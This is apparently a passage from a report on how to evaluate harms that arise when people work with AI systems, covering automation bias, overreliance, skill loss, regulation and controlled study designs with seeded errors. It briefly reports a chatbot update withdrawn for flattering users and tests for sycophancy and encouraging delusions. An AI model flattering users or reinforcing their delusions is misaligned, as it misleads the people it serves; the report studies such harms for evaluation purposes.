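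An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. A shift of 1 percentage point could mean that one person in 100 changed sides while the other 99 did not change their views. Rare harms are even harder to detect. If 1,000 people use a chatbot for eight weeks and none of them develops a delusion, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, or 300,000 people among 100 million users.

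## What present evaluations measure and what they leave out

Several groups may test an AI model before a hospital pharmacy uses it, and all of them can miss an interaction harm. Suppose a company develops a new model for checking doses and sells it to a hospital. The table shows one plausible way such a harm could go undetected.

| Stage | Who tests | What they measure | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
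| Benchmark | Developer | Right answers on 1,000 fixed prescriptions | Whether a pharmacist notices the wrong answers |
| Adversarial testing | Testers playing attackers | Whether someone can make the model give dangerous advice | Errors that mislead a person who wants the right answer |
| Release decision | Developer's managers | Earlier results, and whether trial users like the model | Harm that users don't notice or even enjoy |
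| Acceptance test | Hospital | Accuracy on its own past prescriptions | What staff do after six months of daily use |
| Incident report | Hospital and regulator | Events that somebody traces to the system | Errors that look like the pharmacist's own |

A benchmark shows how often a model errs, but users may do poorly even with a model that scores well. In Bean's medical experiment, the models' exam scores were largely unrelated to how well users did. Average accuracy can also mislead about the model itself. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) discusses software that looks for plasma cells in bone marrow. The share of plasma cells helps doctors diagnose a blood cancer, and it may be only 1% to 15%. If it is 5%, a program that never reports a plasma cell is still right about 95% of the cells. Gitau adds that a validated and approved system carries authority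 with the pathologists who use it. Passing a test may therefore lead people to check the system's results less.

Adversarial testing, or red teaming, often involves people and long conversations, but it usually assumes a malicious user, as Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues note in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (2025). A tester who tricks the model into recommending a lethal dose knows that the dose is lethal, whereas a pharmacist who wants a safe dose may not recognise a wrong one.

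A developer can also make a bad release decision after trying a model on real users. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered people too much. The company later wrote that its standard evaluations had looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific evaluation for sycophancy to weigh against the favourable results. Asking users what they liked could not replace such an evaluation, because Cheng's experiments showed that people tend to prefer an adviser who agrees with them.

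If the hospital then runs the model on its own past prescriptions, it repeats the developer's benchmark with local data. That is worth doing, but it still involves no pharmacist. If a pharmacist later approves a wrong dose and someone notices, the hospital may well record it as her mistake because her name is on the approval. The developer may never hear of it.

### Three layers of evaluation

The best-known account of these gaps is *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind. It divides evaluation into three layers. *Capability* evaluation examines the model and its technical parts, including its outputs, training data and filters. *Human interaction* evaluation examines what happens to people who use the system, and how well people and system perform together. *Systemic impact* evaluation examines effects on society,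 the economy and the environment.

In their misinformation example, researchers can measure how often a model states falsehoods (capability), whether readers believe them (human interaction) and whether public trust in shared media declines (systemic impact). Automation bias and deskilling belong mainly to the human interaction layer. A feedback loop through police records or web text also needs evaluation at the systemic layer, because no individual user can see it.

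In *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, Weidinger and Isaac (2023) collected all the safety evaluations of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. They report that 85.6% dealt with capability, 9.1% with human interaction and 5.3% with systemic impact.

These percentages are based on the number of evaluations, so a list of test prompts counts as much as a month-long trial with a thousand people. They also leave out methods that nobody had yet applied to generative AI, including those from decades of research on pilots and plant operators. Static tests cost little to produce, so they would probably outnumber human studies even in a field with enough of both. It is more telling that Weidinger and colleagues found few evaluations of any kind for some risks, including harms to human autonomy.

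The survey is now three years old, and most of the experiments with language models that bear on these harms came later. Ibrahim and colleagues still conclude that most evaluations score individual responses, but one of the two reviews they cite for this is the 2023 survey. They report that about 9% of papers at two leading AI conferences from 2021 to 2023 used data from human participants, but that figure covers every kind of AI research, so it can't update the survey's finding. The imbalance was real in 2023, but its present size is uncertain.

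### What a test can get wrong about users

Ibrahim and colleagues identify three shortcomings in current evaluations. They use "interaction harm" only for harms that build up through repeated use. This report also includes harms that can happen right away, such as a pharmacist accepting a wrong dose on her first day of using an AI system. The criticisms apply to both kinds of harm.

Most tests are static, so they miss changes that build up over many harmless-looking replies, as in the nurse's conversation about her colleague. Some model behaviour, such as expressing human-like desires, appears only after several turns, so a test that stops at the first reply can't detect it. Ibrahim and colleagues claim that subtle effects compound over time, but this needs checking case by case, because repeated covert persuasion barely changed people's views in the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues.

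Evaluators also tend to assume a single "universal" user. Researchers or online workers write most of the test prompts, although real users differ in expertise, language and state of mind. Ibrahim and colleagues cite studies in which the dangerous requests that models refused depended on who seemed to be asking, and in which models showed bias against African American English.

Evaluations that assume an average user can miss much of a harm. Suppose that one in 20 users of a companion chatbot is isolated, and that 10% of isolated users and 0.5% of ordinary users become dependent on it. Among 10,000 users, 50 isolated users and about 48 ordinary ones become dependent. A trial that recruits only ordinary users will find a rate of 0.5% and miss about half of the cases.

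Most tests measure a model's output instead of its effect on people. A classifier may find manipulative language in a reply, but that doesn't show that the reply influenced anyone. It would also miss the suggestions that misled the radiologists in the mammography experiment, because they contained no persuasive wording.

Fixing one of these shortcomings doesn't fix the others. Bean's simulated patients held full conversations, but they behaved much more alike than real people did. OpenAI's trial of its GPT-4o update had real users but measured whether they liked the model. By Ibrahim's definition, a study with human participants is still static if they only judge single replies.

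### Developers lack the workplace, hospitals lack the model

Weidinger and Isaac suggest that whoever is best placed to test a layer should have the main responsibility for testing it. Model developers can test capabilities, application companies and public authorities can together test human interaction, and wider public bodies can study effects on society. This division is sensible, but testing for a harm that depends on both the model and the workplace requires information that no single party has.

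Calculating the interaction between model and time pressure requires four harm rates, one for each model, old and new, with unhurried users and one for each with hurried users. A developer can test both models on unhurried volunteers. A hospital can compare its quiet and busy shifts, but usually only with the model it has bought. Even if they pool their results, they lack the rate for hurried pharmacists using the old model. The hospital may therefore see more harm on busy shifts without knowing whether the new model is the cause. To find out, it has to measure harm on busy shifts before it switches models, and it may have to repeat this whenever the developer updates the model.

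Each party can also treat the other's work as a safeguard. The developer may list the pharmacist's check in its risk assessment as protection against wrong doses, while the hospital cuts back on checking because the developer reports high accuracy. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economics institute, warns in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea". If no one has tested the human check, the developer has to assume how many errors people catch. If it assumes 90% and hurried pharmacists catch 40%, six times as many errors get through as it predicted.

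Unclear responsibility weakens the incentive to test. Gitau argues that when a diagnosis made with AI harms a patient, it remains unsettled whether responsibility should fall on the clinician who accepted the diagnosis, the developer of an overconfident model or the institution that installed the model.

Large companies rarely mention these risks in public. In *Unmitigated?* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues searched 539 documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Of the top 100, 96 used AI systems in their organisation, products or services. Only six acknowledged overreliance and unsafe use as a risk, and only four acknowledged loss of human agency, while 41 acknowledged discrimination. Yet in the Delphi study run by the same team, overreliance had ranked eighth of 24 risks when AI experts chose their top concerns.

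The study measured what companies disclose, so it can't show how many of them test. A company may study overreliance privately, or mention it in an annual report and do nothing about it. The sample also leaves out several leading AI developers because they were not listed on a stock exchange. Still, outsiders can learn little from these disclosures. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported some measure against AI risks, but rarely in enough detail for the researchers to link it to a particular risk.

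### What the EU's AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act has rules on both automation bias and feedback loops, but they don't apply yet. They cover "high-risk" systems, which include many used in medicine, hiring, education and credit scoring. Under an amendment signed in July 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as many medical devices.

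Even then, systems already on the market will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Commission may also limit the requirements for products whose own safety laws give equal protection.

According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, suppliers must provide a high-risk system in a way that enables human overseers to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. The article doesn't specify how many errors an overseer must catch or require a particular test of person and system together.

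Awareness is a weak standard. In Skitka's flight simulator study, students who had learned about automation bias still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. A supplier that gave every pharmacist the same lesson would have a good argument that it had met the awareness requirement.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each misses 40% of false matches and their errors are independent, both miss only 16%. But if the same misleading resemblance fools both, they can both miss as many as 40%, so the second check is worth testing too.

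Article 9, on risk management, contains a broader duty to test. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, suppliers must test high-risk systems before they go on sale, against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. The tests must ensure that a system meets all the requirements in that part of the Act, including human oversight. This gives regulators a good argument for demanding evidence that oversight works. A supplier could, for example, set a minimum share of seeded errors that pharmacists must catch. But the Act doesn't prescribe any metric, and testing in real-world conditions is optional.

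Article 9 also covers only risks that a supplier can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Suppliers must consider the expected context of use and the training that users will probably have, but they can't control a hospital's decision to halve its pharmacy staff. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) similarly argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on suppliers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias.

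*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check compliance. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that staff have had training and that a stop button exists. Researchers can also have overseers monitor a system for a set time and measure whether they notice errors, step in when necessary and override the right outputs. Checklists need few resources, but they may lead auditors to assume that oversight works. Experiments provide evidence of whether it does, but they require expertise, may not carry over to another workplace and may need repeating after an update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for instance by running an experiment when the checklist result is unclear. However, a clear checklist result can still be wrong, so high-stakes uses probably need the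 experiment anyway.

Technical standards could settle what counts as enough testing. According to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025), only one of the standards requested for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it covers suppliers' quality management.

The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page is more demanding about feedback loops, but narrower. Developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any loops that remain. The article sets no particular test for this. Its wording may not cover a dose-checking system that stays fixed in use while its developer trains next year's version on the doses that pharmacists approved, though this would create the same loop more slowly.

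Suppliers and organisations that use AI must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, meaning the knowledge to use these systems sensibly. The July amendment clarifies that they don't have to guarantee any level of literacy, and the duty doesn't require them to test whether staff catch errors.

The duty to report serious incidents with high-risk systems also starts on the same dates in 2027 and 2028, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. Such reports may reveal a fatal dose, but they are poorly suited to detecting skill loss, which does not happen at a single moment.

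### General-purpose models, and rules in the US and UK

Chatbots built on general-purpose models may fall outside the high-risk rules. Draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 could change that. The law firm Hogan Lovells reads them as covering general-purpose products whose documentation doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. The firm adds that suppliers can't avoid the high-risk class just by putting a human in charge.

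The EU has a voluntary code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists four risks that need particular attention under the code: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers who sign must also consider other large-scale risks, including those to public health and societal well-being. They could count overreliance or emotional dependence among these, but neither is one of the four listed risks.

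According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code requires developers to test for the risks it covers using state-of-the-art methods that bring out a model's full abilities. These methods must match the skills of potential attackers and the context in which the developer expects people to use the model. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives benchmarks, red teaming and human uplift studies as examples of suitable evaluations.

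A human uplift study measures how much better people do at a task with a model than without it, usually to find out whether the model would help an attacker. Because this design already tests people and a model together, researchers could use much the same one to measure how many of a model's errors pharmacists accept. The code's closest category to interaction harm is harmful manipulation, but it concerns strategic attempts to distort beliefs or behaviour, so a chatbot that agrees too readily with a lonely user fits it poorly.

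American guidance covers more of these harms but is mostly voluntary. In 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology published a risk profile for generative AI that includes automation bias, overreliance and emotional entanglement. It suggests voluntary actions for measuring and managing such risks.

Testing with users is better established for medical devices. For devices whose misuse could cause serious harm, 2016 guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration recommends that manufacturers watch at least 15 people from each user group carry out the critical tasks. An error that one user in ten makes has a 79% chance of appearing at least once among 15 people, while an error that one in 50 makes has a 26% chance. These short sessions are good at finding a confusing screen, but they can't show whether users will stop checking the output after three months.

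In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute set out an approach in 2024 that includes automated tests, red teaming and human uplift studies. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, has gone further on oversight by advising organisations to monitor how often human reviewers accept or reject an AI system's output. Reviewers who routinely agree and can't show that they made a genuine assessment may not count as meaningful human involvement. The agreement rate is easy to collect but hard to interpret. If a system is right 94% of the time, a perfect reviewer agrees with it in 94% of cases, and a careless reviewer who accepts everything agrees in 100%. Adding known errors to the output would distinguish the two much more clearly.

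### Developers' own frameworks and system cards

Leading developers have safety frameworks, policies that set out which dangers they test for and what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. The 2025 versions dealt mainly with catastrophes. OpenAI's framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, but dropped persuasion, whereas Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison of developers' methods, the examples of adapting computing power to bring out a model's abilities came from tests for cyberattacks and weapons.

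Developers do test for some interaction harms outside these frameworks, and they report the results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI included measurements of sycophancy in its system card for GPT-5, in August 2025. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a month later, describes long conversations in which another model played the user. It includes scores for sycophancy and for encouraging a user's delusions. In October 2025, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies to its standard tests before release. It reported that an updated GPT-5 met the company's guidelines in 97% of difficult conversations about emotional reliance, up from 50%.

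These tests are an advance, and a sycophancy test might have stopped the GPT-4o update. But they measure the model's replies, not their effects on users. The rise from 50% to 97% shows that the model more often follows the guidelines OpenAI wrote with advice from clinicians. Finding out how many fewer users become dependent would require following users over time. Overreliance on factual advice is even harder to detect from replies alone, because the same confident answer can help one person and mislead another who has no time to check it.

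### The case for testing the model alone

Developers have good reasons to start with model-only tests. A study that needs 2,000 half-hour sessions with pharmacists at $60 an hour would cost $60,000 for their time alone, and recruiting them may take months. A developer can run 2,000 fixed questions on every new version overnight, before anyone outside the company has used it. The questions also stay the same, whereas a pharmacist who has seen one planted error may be more alert to the next.

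For dangerous capabilities, testing the model alone can be the better method. If experts who try hard can't get a model to give useful help with a weapon, an amateur probably can't either. The result applies to all users, as long as the testers have found the model's full abilities. Ibrahim and colleagues also accept that static tests work well for toxic or illegal content, where the only task is to classify the output.

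Model-only tests can also put an upper limit on some interaction harms. If a model gives wrong advice in 1% of real cases, people can't accept wrong advice in more than 1% of them, however careless they are. But this limit holds only if the test cases resemble what users type, and the models in Bean's study did much worse in conversation than on complete written cases. The error rate also doesn't limit how much skill people lose or how lonely they become, since both can happen even when every answer is correct.

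A compromise is to use cheap tests to decide which models need expensive ones. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, recommends such a tiered strategy for large-scale risks, with a model's capabilities as one of two triggers. Capability would be a poor trigger for testing interaction harms, because weak systems also cause these harms, as Skitka's simple simulator aid did. The number of users, the stakes and the difficulty of checking an answer would be better triggers.

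Human studies can also make later model-only tests more useful. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that if an experiment shows that a certain kind of reply makes people more dependent or less likely to check answers, developers can look for that kind of reply in every new version. The model-only test would then have a known connection to harm, though researchers would have to confirm that connection again as users and their habits change.

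## Controlled studies of people and systems together

A hospital can run a controlled study of whether its pharmacists catch a dose-checking system's errors by having similar pharmacists check the same prescriptions under different conditions. Ibrahim and colleagues propose three principles for designing such a study. Researchers should build scenarios around what users want and how they work with the system, measure effects on people as well as the system's output, and choose a form of human participation that suits the question.

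### Scenarios, users and tasks

Researchers first have to decide whose harm to measure. Besides deliberate misuse, Ibrahim and colleagues describe two kinds of unintended harm. The first is harm to the user, as when someone relies on a sympathetic chatbot and delays getting professional help. The second is harm to another person, as when a manager rejects a job applicant because of a biased recommendation. When a pharmacist accepts a wrong dose, the patient suffers, so a study that only surveyed pharmacists about their experience would miss the harm.

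A study's result may also not hold when people work with the system in a different way. A user can write a report with it, hand it a whole task, take its suggestions while doing the work herself, contribute a separate part to a shared project, or just chat. For example, a pharmacist who catches most errors when the system only makes suggestions may catch far fewer once the hospital lets it approve routine prescriptions.

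Live experiments give researchers the most control but cost the most. Chat logs show real behaviour at scale, including rare events, but they raise privacy problems and rarely show what caused what. Simulated users are useful for scenarios that would be unethical to try on people.

The best participants for a live study are the people who will use the system, but researchers seldom recruit them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people followed AI advice appropriately. Twenty used novices or online crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI system.

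The test cases should include some that the person gets right and the system gets wrong, as well as the reverse. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed an experiment in which people and an AI system tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better that even a perfectly rational person would have gained little by also using her own judgement, so the experiment could hardly have shown people and AI together doing better than the AI alone. A pilot study would reveal this problem.

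### Comparison groups and randomisation

Researchers need to test the person alone, the system alone and both together on the same cases. Comparing the joint result with the person's shows whether the system helps, and comparing it with the system's shows whether the person adds anything. The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues had no group working without the system, so it could not show whether the system helped.

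Researchers also need to define what working "alone" means. If pharmacists normally use a drug database, taking it away from the comparison group would make the AI look better than it is. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations, suggests giving the comparison group the same screen with the AI features switched off. Otherwise researchers may credit the AI's advice with a benefit that came from a better layout.

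The hospital would have to randomise both the model and time pressure to measure an interaction between them. Some pharmacists would use the old model and some the new one, and half of each group would work under a tight deadline. This would give the four harm rates that the interaction formula requires.

Researchers can randomise people or cases. If each pharmacist checks half her cases with the system and half without it, she serves as her own comparison, so the study needs fewer people. But what she learns from the system may affect her work without it, as happened to the medical students who learned a mistake from an AI. Randomising people avoids that problem unless they talk to each other. If they do, randomising whole wards or teams may be better. The guidelines also recommend measuring people's expertise and experience with AI first, then randomising within groups of similar people.

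Some participants will not follow their assignment. Suppose the system lowers accuracy by 10 points, but 30% of the comparison group secretly use a similar chatbot with the same effect. The measured difference shrinks to 7 points. The main analysis should still keep everyone in their assigned group, because regrouping people by what they did would undo the randomisation. Researchers can use logs of actual use to help estimate how far the result understates the effect.

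### What to measure

Ibrahim and colleagues recommend writing down the suspected chain of causes before starting the study. For example, a fluent explanation might make an AI system's answer look reliable, leading a pharmacist to skip the patient's record and approve a wrong dose. The researchers would then vary the explanation, log whether she opened the record, and count the wrong doses she approved. If she opens the record just as often with the fluent explanation but approves more wrong doses, the explanation is causing harm, though not in the way they suspected.

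Questionnaires can't replace counts of what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of how much they relied on an AI correlated at only 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, which means the ratings explained about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Questionnaires may still be useful for outcomes that only the participant can report, such as loneliness.

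Researchers who measure twenty outcomes will probably find a difference in one of them by chance, so the guidelines recommend naming a single main outcome in a public plan before the study starts. They also set a stricter threshold for new claims about the effects of AI (a p-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05) and recommend recording harms such as skill loss in every group. The guidelines draw on long experience in other fields, but nobody has yet tested whether following them improves studies of AI.

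### Seeding errors

If a dose-checking system is wrong in 1% of cases, a pharmacist who checks 200 prescriptions will encounter about two errors, which is too few to tell a careful pharmacist from a careless one. Researchers solve this problem by deliberately adding errors, called seeded errors, so that mistakes are more frequent and they know where each added one is.

The most realistic errors are ones that a model has actually made, since errors that researchers invent may be easier or harder to spot. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) used a model that detected fake hotel reviews with 86% accuracy. They chose the reviews so that each participant saw eight that the model got right and eight that it got wrong. A study of the pharmacy system also needs both safe doses that the system flags and dangerous doses that it doesn't, because pharmacists may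 catch one kind of error much more often than the other.

One group of doctors should use a system with seeded errors, and a second group should use the same system without them. *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) describes a registered trial with this design, and Qazi's first trial also used it. Reviewers score the doctors' answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

Seeding errors involves some deception, since warning participants about each error would defeat the purpose. The least deceptive approach is to tell them that the advice may be wrong, without saying where or how often. If a study needs more deception, the guidelines require approval from an ethics board and a debriefing. The debriefing should correct each seeded error individually, because participants may otherwise remember a wrong dose as a right one and use it at work.

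No error planted for the study should be able to reach a real patient. The safest material is old or invented prescriptions that nobody will dispense. Participants also need protection, because a pharmacist who misses six errors out of ten may fear for her job. The researchers should not share individual results with her employer. This also gives her less reason to be unusually careful during the study.

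### The two-step design

In the two-step design, a person answers, sees the system's advice and then answers again. Schemmer and colleagues use it to calculate two rates. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch to the advice when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often people keep their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. Someone who always knew which advice to follow would score 100% on both.

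Suppose pharmacists make 200 decisions about whether a dose is safe, and never change an answer that the system agrees with. Since a dose is either safe or not, one side must be right when they disagree with the system.

| First answer | System's advice | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 110 | 110 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 28 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30 | 0 |
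| **Total** | | **200** | **146** |

The pharmacists switched from a wrong answer to the system's right one in 28 of 40 cases (70%), but they also gave up a right answer for the system's wrong one in 12 of 20 (60%). Their accuracy rose from 65% to 73%, a net gain that doesn't show how many right answers the advice spoiled. If a spoiled answer does more than 2.3 times as much harm as a corrected one prevents, the advice does more harm than good.

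The 60% could not be calculated without the first answers. The system was wrong in 50 cases, and the final answer agreed with it in 42 of them, so in a one-step study, people would appear to have accepted 84% of the wrong advice. But in 30 of those 42 cases, the pharmacists had made the same mistake before they saw the advice.

Reporting the two rates separately matters because they can move in opposite directions, and an average could hide both effects. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that used examples made people more likely to switch to right advice than explanations that listed important features. But people who saw examples were less likely to keep their own answer when the advice was wrong than people who saw no explanation.

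A combined score can also improve without any gain in safety. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 points with another. But people overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In Schemmer's own experiment with 200 people, the main problem was the opposite one, rejecting good advice. Without explanations, participants switched to correct advice only 29.6% of the time, but they kept their own answers against wrong advice 71.9% of the time. Highlighting the words that had influenced the model raised the rate of switching to correct advice to 38.9%, a barely statistically significant increase, and left resistance to wrong advice about the same. If a hospital saw such results, warning staff against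 trusting the system would not address the main problem.

### Following too often, or following the wrong advice

People can lose accuracy by following the system too often or too rarely, or by following it the right number of times but on the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues separate these two sources of loss. They define the *reliance level* as the share of disagreements in which the person follows the system. In the pharmacy example, the pharmacists did so in 28 + 12 = 40 of 60 disagreements, or 67%.

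The method compares three accuracies. Let B be the accuracy people achieved. Let R be the best accuracy anyone could achieve by choosing between the person's first answer and the system's advice in each case. Let Rᵐ be the best accuracy possible for someone who follows the system exactly as often as these people did, but picks the best cases in which to do so. Then

reliance loss = R − Rᵐ

discrimination loss = Rᵐ − B

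With perfect hindsight, the pharmacists could have chosen the right side in all 60 disagreements, so R is (110 + 60)/200, or 85%. They would have followed the system 40 times, as they actually did, so Rᵐ is also 85%. The reliance loss is therefore zero, and the whole loss of 12 percentage points comes from failing to tell good advice from bad. Telling these pharmacists to trust the system less would be poor advice, because they already follow it as often as they should.

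The participants were right in 73% of cases and would have been right in 75% if they had always followed the system. When they overrode it, they were wrong 12 times and right 8 times.

Perfect hindsight is an unfair standard, because the pharmacists may have had no way to recognise some of the errors. Guo and colleagues therefore also calculate a lower benchmark based only on broad patterns in the available information. Suppose the system shows either high or low confidence in each case, and in the 60 disagreements it is right in 32 of 36 high-confidence cases and 8 of 24 low-confidence ones. The best simple rule is then to follow it only when its confidence is high.

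| | With perfect hindsight | Using only the confidence display |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible accuracy (R) | 85% | 79% |
| Best accuracy when following 40 of 60 times (Rᵐ) | 85% | 78.3% |
| Actual accuracy (B) | 73% | 73% |
| Reliance loss | 0 points | 0.7 points |
| Discrimination loss | 12 points | 5.3 points |

The total loss is half as large by this fairer standard, but most of it still comes from poor discrimination. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between R and the performance of the person or the system alone, whichever is better, which makes studies easier to compare. They can also replace accuracy with a score that penalizes a missed dangerous dose more than a needless call to a doctor.

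Their method changed the interpretation of an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. Bansal's team suspected that explaining the advice failed to help because it made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Following it on the wrong questions reduced their performance much more. An explanation that shows when the AI tends to fail may therefore help more than one that only lowers people's trust.

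### Taking the system away

A withdrawal test for skill needs measurements at several points in time. The hospital could run one as follows:

1. All the pharmacists check a set of prescriptions without the system, before anyone knows who will get it.
2. The researchers randomly assign half of them to use the system for six months, while the other half work as before.
3. Both groups check a new set of equally difficult prescriptions without the system.
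4. Both groups take a similar test again some weeks later, after the first group has gone on working without the system.

Suppose the AI group's accuracy is 85% at baseline, 79% after six months and 84% at the delayed retest, while the control group's is 85%, 87% and 88%. The effect after six months is (79 − 85) − (87 − 85) = −8 percentage points. At the delayed retest, it is (84 − 85) − (88 − 85) = −4 points. Half of the loss disappeared within weeks, which suggests some of it was a change of habit. The colonoscopy studies could not distinguish a change of habit from a loss of skill.

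The first withdrawal test may provide some of the practice that restores the skill. The control group takes the same test, but people who are out of practice may gain more from it. The researchers can check for this by having some pharmacists in each group take only the delayed test.

The tests need safe doses as well as dangerous ones. A pharmacist who becomes more suspicious will catch more dangerous doses even if she is no better at recognising them, because she queries more doses of every kind. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues raise this problem about Cabitza and Vicente's experiment on learning to diagnose, where higher unaided accuracy on one type of case could have reflected either better knowledge or a greater tendency to give a particular answer. Reporting accuracy separately for safe and dangerous doses would help distinguish better recognition from greater suspicion.

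If a hospital can't withhold the system from half its staff, it can compare two versions. One group of pharmacists might see the system's flags immediately, and the other only after making their own decisions. Such a study would show which version preserves more skill, but not whether pharmacists lose skill with either one.

The researchers could also add a final session in which everyone uses the system with errors planted in its output, to test whether people who have lost skill miss more of them. The control group would need some training first, so that unfamiliarity with the system did not distort the comparison.

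### How many people, and who drops out

Seeding errors reduces the number of cases each person must check. To encounter five errors, a pharmacist would need to check about 500 prescriptions at a natural error rate of 1%, but only about 50 if the researchers raise the rate to 10%.

Suppose the hospital expects pharmacists to catch 60% of errors in one group and 40% in another. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual threshold of 0.05, it needs about 95 errors per group if they are all independent. But errors that the same person sees are not independent, because a careless pharmacist is likely to miss several. If each person sees m errors and the correlation between them is ρ, the required number grows by a factor of

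1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With five errors per person and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8. The study then needs about 171 errors, or 34 people, in each group. Showing each person ten errors instead of five would only reduce the number of people per group to about 27, so extra participants add more information than extra errors.

A stricter threshold of 0.005 raises the number of people needed per group from 34 to about 58. Detecting a difference of 10 points instead of 20 takes about 140 per group at the usual threshold. Testing an interaction takes roughly four times as many people as testing a simple difference, according to the guidelines. Most studies are too small for that. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running trials of language models. The median trial they discussed had 110 participants.

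Dropout can bias a trial even when the groups were balanced at the start. Suppose 20 of 100 pharmacists lose 20 points of accuracy and the other 80 lose nothing, so the average loss is 4 points. If 10 of those 20 leave because they find the test without the system too unpleasant, the average loss among the remaining 90 is only 2.2 points. The trial would miss almost half of the harm because only pharmacists who had lost accuracy dropped out.

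Selective participation has already affected a study of productivity. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, randomly allowed or forbade AI on software tasks that developers submitted. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR concluded that the results were unreliable and probably understated how much AI speeds up the work.

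METR's pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour also contributed. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, higher pay and fixed tasks that developers can't choose. A withdrawal test could use all three. Its researchers should also report dropout separately for each group, because refusing to work without the system may itself be a sign of dependence.

### Does the experiment change what it measures?

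Each of the main objections to these studies has a design that answers at least part of it.

| Objection | Design that helps | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Answering first changes behaviour | Compare people who see advice at once with people who work alone | Which individuals the advice misled |
| Volunteers differ from workers | Recruit future users and give them realistic cases | Whether they are more careful when researchers are watching |
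| Frequent errors alter trust | Analyse each person's first error separately, or vary the error rate | How trust develops over months |
| The model changes before the study ends | Freeze one version and keep the cases for a repeat | Whether a newer model's errors are harder to spot |

Answering first makes people think about a case before they see the AI's advice, which many would not do at work. It may also make them defend their first answer. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had people answer first, so any effect would affect most of the field. Guo and colleagues describe one direct comparison, by Fogliato and colleagues, in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Accuracy did not clearly differ between those who answered first and those who saw the AI's prediction immediately. This result is mildly reassuring, but it comes from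 a single experiment with online workers.

The objection is more serious for omission errors. A pharmacist who has already judged every dose can't skip one because the system did not flag it, so the two-step design prevents the behaviour it is supposed to detect. It is better to randomly assign some pharmacists to work alone and others to see the system's output from the start. Suppose those working alone judge 70% of the seeded cases correctly and those with the system 45%. Then the system caused errors in at least 25 of every 70 cases (36%) that pharmacists would otherwise have judged correctly. A hospital that can run both designs should use the two-step design to learn why people follow advice and the randomised one to estimate the harm.

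Study participants can behave differently from people at work, which can bias results either way. Crowd workers who lose a few cents for a wrong answer may accept advice that a pharmacist would check. But pharmacists in a study may check more than they would at work, because they have no queue of patients and know that somebody will look at their answers. Studies with lay people are a cheap way to compare designs, as long as researchers test the best ones on professionals before drawing conclusions about a workplace. Deadlines and interruptions can make the sessions more realistic, but researchers have to study ordinary work to learn what people do when nobody is watching.

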